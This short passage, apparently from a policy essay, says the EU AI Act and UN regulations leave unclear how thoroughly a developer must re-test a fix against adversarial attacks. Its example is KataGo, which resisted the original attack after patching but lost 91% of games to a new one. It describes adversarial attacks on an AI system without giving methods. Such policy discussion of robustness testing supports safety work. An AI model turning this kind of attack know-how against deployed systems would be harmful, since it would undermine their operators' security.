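Neither the AI Act nor the UN regulations specify how hard a developer must try to break a repair before relying on it. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, which leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A developer who retested only the original attack would have approved the December 2023 version of KataGo, which never lost to that attack but lost 91% of its games to another.
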